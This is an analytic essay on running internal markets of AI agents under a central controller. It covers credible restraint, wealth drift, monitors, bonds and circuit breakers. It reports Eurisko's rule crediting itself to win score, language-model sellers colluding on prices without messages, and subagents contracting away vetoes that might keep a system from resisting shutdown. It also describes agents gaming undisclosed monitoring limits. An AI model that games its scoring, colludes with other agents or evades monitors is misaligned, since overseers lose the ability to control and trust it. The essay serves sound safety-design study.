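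Having several producers also favours prices, because a price leads those with low costs to make more and those with high costs to make less. If ten programs share the work in the second version, and their cost surprises are independent, the price gains 19 instead of losing 96. But copies of one model may well misjudge costs in the same way. If the correlation between their costs is 0.5, the price loses 38, and if they always err together, it loses the full 96. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) shows that independent regulators can use the same comparison of slopes when pollution from each jurisdiction affects the others, provided that their uncertainties are independent.

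Software can avoid much of the dilemma. The centre could publish a schedule that pays 10 for the 50th batch, 9 for the 51st and so on, matching its marginal benefit from each batch. In the second version, the program would make about 47 or 53 batches, and the loss would disappear. Weitzman set such schedules aside because complicated instructions take a lot of work to draw up and are hard to understand, but this is much less of a problem for programs. The centre still has to know what the batches are worth to it.

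Weitzman also noted that companies almost never controlled their internal activities by setting prices and letting divisions maximise profit. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a limited scale about a decade earlier and gone back to ordinary planning. Weitzman acknowledged that economies of scale inside companies may explain this. Another possible explanation is that managers find it hard to leave an internal market alone.

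### The promise not to meddle

The economist Oliver Williamson asked why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. The large firm could copy the market inside itself and intervene only when doing so would help, so it should never do worse than the market. Williamson answered that nobody would believe a promise to intervene only for good reasons, because no court would enforce it. Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, finds an early version of the problem in Mises, who argued that managers will not take a long view if a planning board can always overrule them.

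The same reasoning applies to a program that invests. An agent might spend 40 units on an index of a large body of code, expecting to earn 100 from later jobs that use it. If the centre reassigns those jobs with probability $p$, the agent expects to earn $100(1-p)$, so it should build the index only if $p$ is below 60%. Even if each reassignment is sensible when the centre makes it, the prospect of reassignment can stop agents from building worthwhile indexes.

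A centre that cares about its reputation can make a partly credible promise not to intervene, which agents can rely on only when intervening would save little. Suppose its restraint leads agents to make investments worth 30 units a round to the centre, and the centre values each round 10% less than the one before. If agents would never trust it again after a broken promise, the centre would lose 270 units of future benefit by breaking it. It would therefore keep the promise when intervening would save 100 units and break it when intervening would save 300. If agents would forgive it after three rounds, it would lose only about 73 units and would intervene in both cases.

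### What happened at Oticon

Foss's main case is Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids whose share of the world market had fallen from 15% in 1979 to 7% by the end of 1987. In 1991 its chief executive, Lars Kolind, abolished the departments at headquarters and set up what he called the "spaghetti organization". Any employee could propose a project, advertise it on an electronic bulletin board and recruit colleagues, who chose which projects to join. Project leaders competed for staff and negotiated their pay. A committee of Kolind and three managers had to approve each project, but the formal test was loose. The project had to relate to Oticon's business and make a positive return over three years, at a discount rate of 30%.

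The early results were good. Oticon revived shelved projects, halved development time and brought out 15 new products by 1993, after launching none in the last years of the old structure. Revenue grew from 477 million kroner in 1991 to 1,087 million in 1996, and the profit margin rose from 1.8% to 12.8%.

But the committee often stopped projects it had approved, or changed their staff or priority. Its members thought they could judge a project's prospects better than its team could, and that a flexible company had to work this way. Employees, who had heard they were free to run their own projects, grew increasingly frustrated. In 1995 they complained at a large meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!" From 1996, Oticon brought back layers of managers, who started most projects and appointed their leaders. They examined proposals more carefully and rarely stopped a project once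 it was under way.

Foss considers other explanations. Employees could leave a project whenever they liked, and many joined more projects than they had time for. About 70 projects ran at once, and the committee kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest. Some teams also withheld knowledge from rival teams. Foss thinks that better project management could have fixed most of these problems, and that meddling was the most likely decisive cause. This conclusion is uncertain because it rests on a single company, and Foss worked mainly from earlier accounts and two interviewees. Oticon also had no internal prices, so the case is evidence about delegation rather than auctions. The experiment may have been worthwhile even though it didn't last, since Foss accepts that the gains probably outweighed the drawbacks for some years.

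The committee's behaviour is still a useful warning. It meddled because it believed it had better information, not out of malice or carelessness. A superintelligence's centre would often have better information than its parts, so it would be tempted to meddle more often than the committee was.

### Whether code can bind the centre

Foss suggests two ways for managers to make restraint credible. They can choose not to learn a project's details, so that they have less reason to interfere, or they can ensure that interfering would harm them, for example by announcing a policy they would be embarrassed to break. Both have counterparts in software. For the first, the centre could encapsulate a project so that the centre can't read its contents, but then it couldn't monitor the project for danger.

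Code might bind the centre more firmly than a manager's promise, because code can enforce the rule. *More on Selective Intervention* explains that traders in a market can take a broken contract to an outside authority, while inside a firm the manager settles the dispute. A centre could write a program that leases a machine to a trader for 30 days and ignores any order to take it back. But if the centre can edit that program, the trader is no safer than before. Miller and Drexler wanted protection in the lowest layer of a system for this reason, but in a system with one owner, the centre controls that layer. To bind itself, the centre would have to put the rule beyond its own reach, perhaps on a network like Ethereum or on hardware whose keys someone else holds.

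If the centre could not stop a trader that turned out to be dangerous, it would lose much more control than it does by handing over a few scheduling decisions. As a compromise, the centre could keep the right to stop anything but pay a price fixed in advance when it does. If it has to refund the 40 units whenever it takes away the indexing agent's jobs, the agent never loses by building the index. The refund would have to go to whoever funded the agent if the agent no longer runs. But an agent that gets its money back either way will build indexes even when it knows that the centre is likely to cancel the jobs.

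Programs may also need less protection from arbitrary intervention than people do. Foss argues that such intervention damages employees' loyalty and enjoyment of their work, as well as their expected income. A simple bidding program loses only the income. But a program that learns from experience will invest less if the centre often cancels profitable work.

### Wealth that changes the priorities

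A centre's budgets reflect its priorities only at the start, because trade then changes the balances. *Comparative Ecology* treats a trader's net worth as a rough measure of how much the trader can affect the market.

Suppose a centre wants two thirds of its processor time to go to checking results and one third to producing them. It gives the checking program 60 units of money and the producing program 30, and each spends the same fraction of its balance every round. If the checker's balance then grows by 1% a round and the producer's by 3%, after 100 rounds the producer has 78% of the money and gets 78% of the processor time, even though nobody decided that checking mattered less. Another system with the same programs and hardware might end up with the opposite priorities because different trades happened to pay off early.

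A tax can slow this down. Under Mirage's 5% tax on savings, a trader that gains 10 units between collections levels off 190 units above its starting balance. But heavy taxes ruined the Hayek machine, which is a market that learns. In such a market, balances also record which programs have done well, so a centre that taxes wealth away gives up some of what the market has learned.

It may be better to separate the two functions of money. In every round, the centre could set new budgets for checking and for producing, and let programs compete for work only within each budget. Wealth would then affect which program does the checking, but not how much checking the system does. The centre would keep the most important decision, but would again have to judge how valuable checking is.

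### Rules that reward themselves

Programs can also gain influence without doing anything useful. The best-known example comes from Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that worked on problems such as war games and chip design. Eurisko consisted of rules of thumb. Some dealt with the problem, while others created new rules or graded existing ones. Each rule had a score for how interesting it was, and rules with higher scores got more processor time.

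In one run of Eurisko, a rule reached the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of creators of every rule that scored well, which made it look like the source of the system's best ideas. Lenat found that Eurisko kept developing new ways to get stuck in loops during long runs. He responded by protecting some of the grading rules from change, but *Comparative Ecology* objects that this also stops those rules from improving, and that it works only if every grading rule is protected.

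The underlying fault was that a rule could raise another rule's score without losing anything itself. Forbidding rules to grade themselves would not have been enough. A rule that gets good grades from a grader benefits when that grader becomes more influential, so it has an incentive to give the grader a kickback. Miller and Drexler proposed replacing scores with money that programs can't create. A rule would charge its users for each use and pay royalties to its creators under a contract, so a newcomer couldn't just add itself to the list of creators. The Hayek machine failed when money leaked in, which is fairly good evidence for this remedy.

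The remedy does not protect the centre's own payments. If the centre pays 5 units for every rule that passes a usefulness test, a worthless rule that can pass has a steady income. Other traders who paid for worthless rules would eventually run out of money, but the centre never does because it issues the money. It has to detect the mistake itself, for example by checking a random sample of what it has paid for.

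### Agreement among sellers

Conserving money also doesn't stop traders from agreeing on prices. In Anthropic's pricing game, language-model sellers did so even without a private channel. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price only by watching the market. So closing private channels is probably not enough to prevent collusion.

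Suppose two agents can each do a certain job at a cost of 4 units, and the centre will pay up to 10 for each of 100 jobs a day. If both agents charge 10 and share the work equally, each makes a profit of 300 units a day. If one agent charges 9.99, it gets all the work and makes 599 on the first day. But if its rival then cuts its price to 4 and keeps it there, the first agent makes no further profit. Had it kept charging 10, it would have made 600 after two days and 3,000 after ten. The threat of such a price cut can therefore keep both agents charging 10 without any messages between them.

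Overpaying in a virtual currency doesn't make the centre poorer, but it does lead the centre to make bad decisions. The centre will turn down a job worth 7 if the agents charge 10, even though the job would cost them only 4.

The centre has remedies that a human regulator lacks. It can replace the agents every day with fresh copies that have no memory and no future income to protect, so the threat of a price war no longer deters them from undercutting one another. Copies of one model might still settle on the same high price because they reason alike. The centre can also keep its own program to do the job at a cost of 5, so the agents can't charge more than 5. This is a good reason for a centre to retain some of its ability to do the work.

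Tomašev and colleagues propose two further defences. Monitors would search transaction records for suspicious patterns, such as money that moves in circles or supposedly independent agents that set the same prices. Agents would also deposit a bond before taking on important work and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had behaved maliciously or negligently. If collusion brings an agent 300 units a day and the overseer has a 10% chance of catching it each day, the bond has to exceed 3,000 units for collusion to lose money on average. New agents are unlikely to have that much, so large bonds protect established agents from competition and make it easier for them to collude.

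Anthropic's pricing game and Yao and colleagues' bidding games are good evidence that language models can collude. It is still unclear how much collusion a centre should expect in ordinary work, because the games are weak evidence about how often it would happen there.

### Whether the whole still has a goal

Even if no trader cheats, the market's choices may not be consistent with a single aim. Miller and Drexler expected this in their open systems, where programs serve different owners. Paying the traders from a single centre gives them a common source of reward, but it doesn't make them agree on every choice.

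John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued in an earlier essay that a group of traders can behave consistently without having one goal. *Why Not Subagents?* revisits the argument using the example of two people, David and John, who have to share a pizza. Each gives every topping a value, and either can veto a change.

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
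| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David will swap mushroom for pepperoni, which both prefer. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. No single scale of values describes the pair's choices. If each refusal meant that the pair valued the two toppings equally, anchovy would be equal to both mushroom and pepperoni, so those two would also be equal, but both people prefer pepperoni. Still, nobody can exploit the pair through a series of swaps that returns them to the topping they started with, because every swap they accept makes both of them better off.

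This seems to suit a centre that wants useful work from a system with no strong aim of its own. If one part of the system can veto any plan that would prevent a shutdown, perhaps the system as a whole will not resist shutdown. The essay mentions Elliott Thornley's proposal to use missing preferences of this kind to make AI systems easier to shut down.

But *Why Not Subagents?* argues that the vetoes are unstable, and Wentworth withdraws the earlier conclusion. Suppose David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy, and if they start with anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni. With vetoes, they refuse both swaps, so David's average value is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they agree in advance to accept both swaps, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and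 John's to 2.

If they are twice as likely to start with anchovy, David can agree to accept the second swap only half the time. They then end up with anchovy as often as before and with pepperoni instead of mushroom, so both still gain. Once a contract permanently removes the vetoes, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, and acts like one agent with one goal. The essay argues that traders will keep making such contracts as long as any preferences are missing, because every contract benefits all of them.

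A market that acquires a goal in this way may be worse for the centre than one without a goal. The traders would have bargained over the goal without the centre, and a part that was supposed to veto certain plans might have sold its veto. The centre could forbid private contracts between traders, which would also make open collusion harder. But some contracts are useful, and if agents can agree on prices by watching each other, they might be able to reach other agreements without a contract.

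The essay sketches its argument rather than fully proving it. The contract is simplest if both traders expect the same offers, and the argument gets harder if they plan ahead or learn as they go. Real markets are also some evidence against it, because traders have had centuries to write such contracts, yet most economists deny that one set of preferences describes a typical market. *Why Not Subagents?* replies that someone could then make money by arranging the missing contracts. People may find these contracts too complicated to negotiate. Advanced AI agents would probably find them easier, so the argument may apply better to a superintelligence's parts than to human traders.

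### Safeguards on paper and in use

Two papers from 2025 propose protections for markets of AI agents. Both are mainly about trade between agents with different owners, but a centre could use many of the same rules internally. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets partly separated from the human economy. Its permeability is how much events on one side can affect the other. The paper recommends that designers set guardrails beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and people often won't be able to supervise them in real time.

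Tomašev and colleagues start from the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. They recommend several layers of defence, because one may work where another fails. The first layer is the market's own rules, and the others are minimum standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole market, and laws. A market could contain smaller ones with barriers between them, so that an agent that runs code would have to go through a monitored gateway to reach an agent that holds data.

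Some of the rules that Tomašev and colleagues propose use prices to correct other prices. An agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so it should pay a high fee. Safety checks, by contrast, need a reward. If an agent with thorough checks charges 12 and one without them charges 10, the second agent wins an ordinary auction, so the market would have to pay a premium of more than 2 for certified safety. Someone has to set these fees and premiums, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

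They also think that a market of agents might be easier to govern than a single powerful mind, because overseers can see transactions more easily than they can interpret thoughts. This is plausible if agents can deal with each other only through channels that the centre records. It is less reassuring if each agent is a powerful mind, as it would be in a superintelligence made of many copies.

Few of these safeguards have a track record in markets like those the papers describe. Tomašev and colleagues write that researchers still need to build and evaluate prototypes, starting with narrow and controllable uses.

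| Safeguard | Purpose | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for each action | Discourage floods of requests | In use on Ethereum, where attackers exploited a charge that was too low |
| Taxes on accumulated resources | Keep any agent from dominating | Mirage taxed savings, but its designers lacked the data to judge the effect |
| Circuit breakers that slow or halt trading | Stop failures from spreading | Stock exchanges use them; a proposal for AI agents |
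| Bonds that agents can lose | Punish malice and negligence | A proposal for AI agents |
| Searches for collusion | Find agents that fix prices | A proposal for AI agents |
| Limits on agents whose abilities suddenly grow | Prevent a runaway increase in capability | A proposal for AI agents |
| Human approval of important actions | Prevent harm outside the market | Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people |

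Circuit breakers might also help with the promise not to meddle. If the centre announces that it will halt trading only when prices or resource use cross certain limits, agents can plan around those limits and still invest. But Tomašev and colleagues want the details of monitoring and oversight hidden from agents, so that agents can't game them. Hiding the exact limits would keep agents from staying just below them, but agents would then have to treat every investment as something the centre might interrupt.
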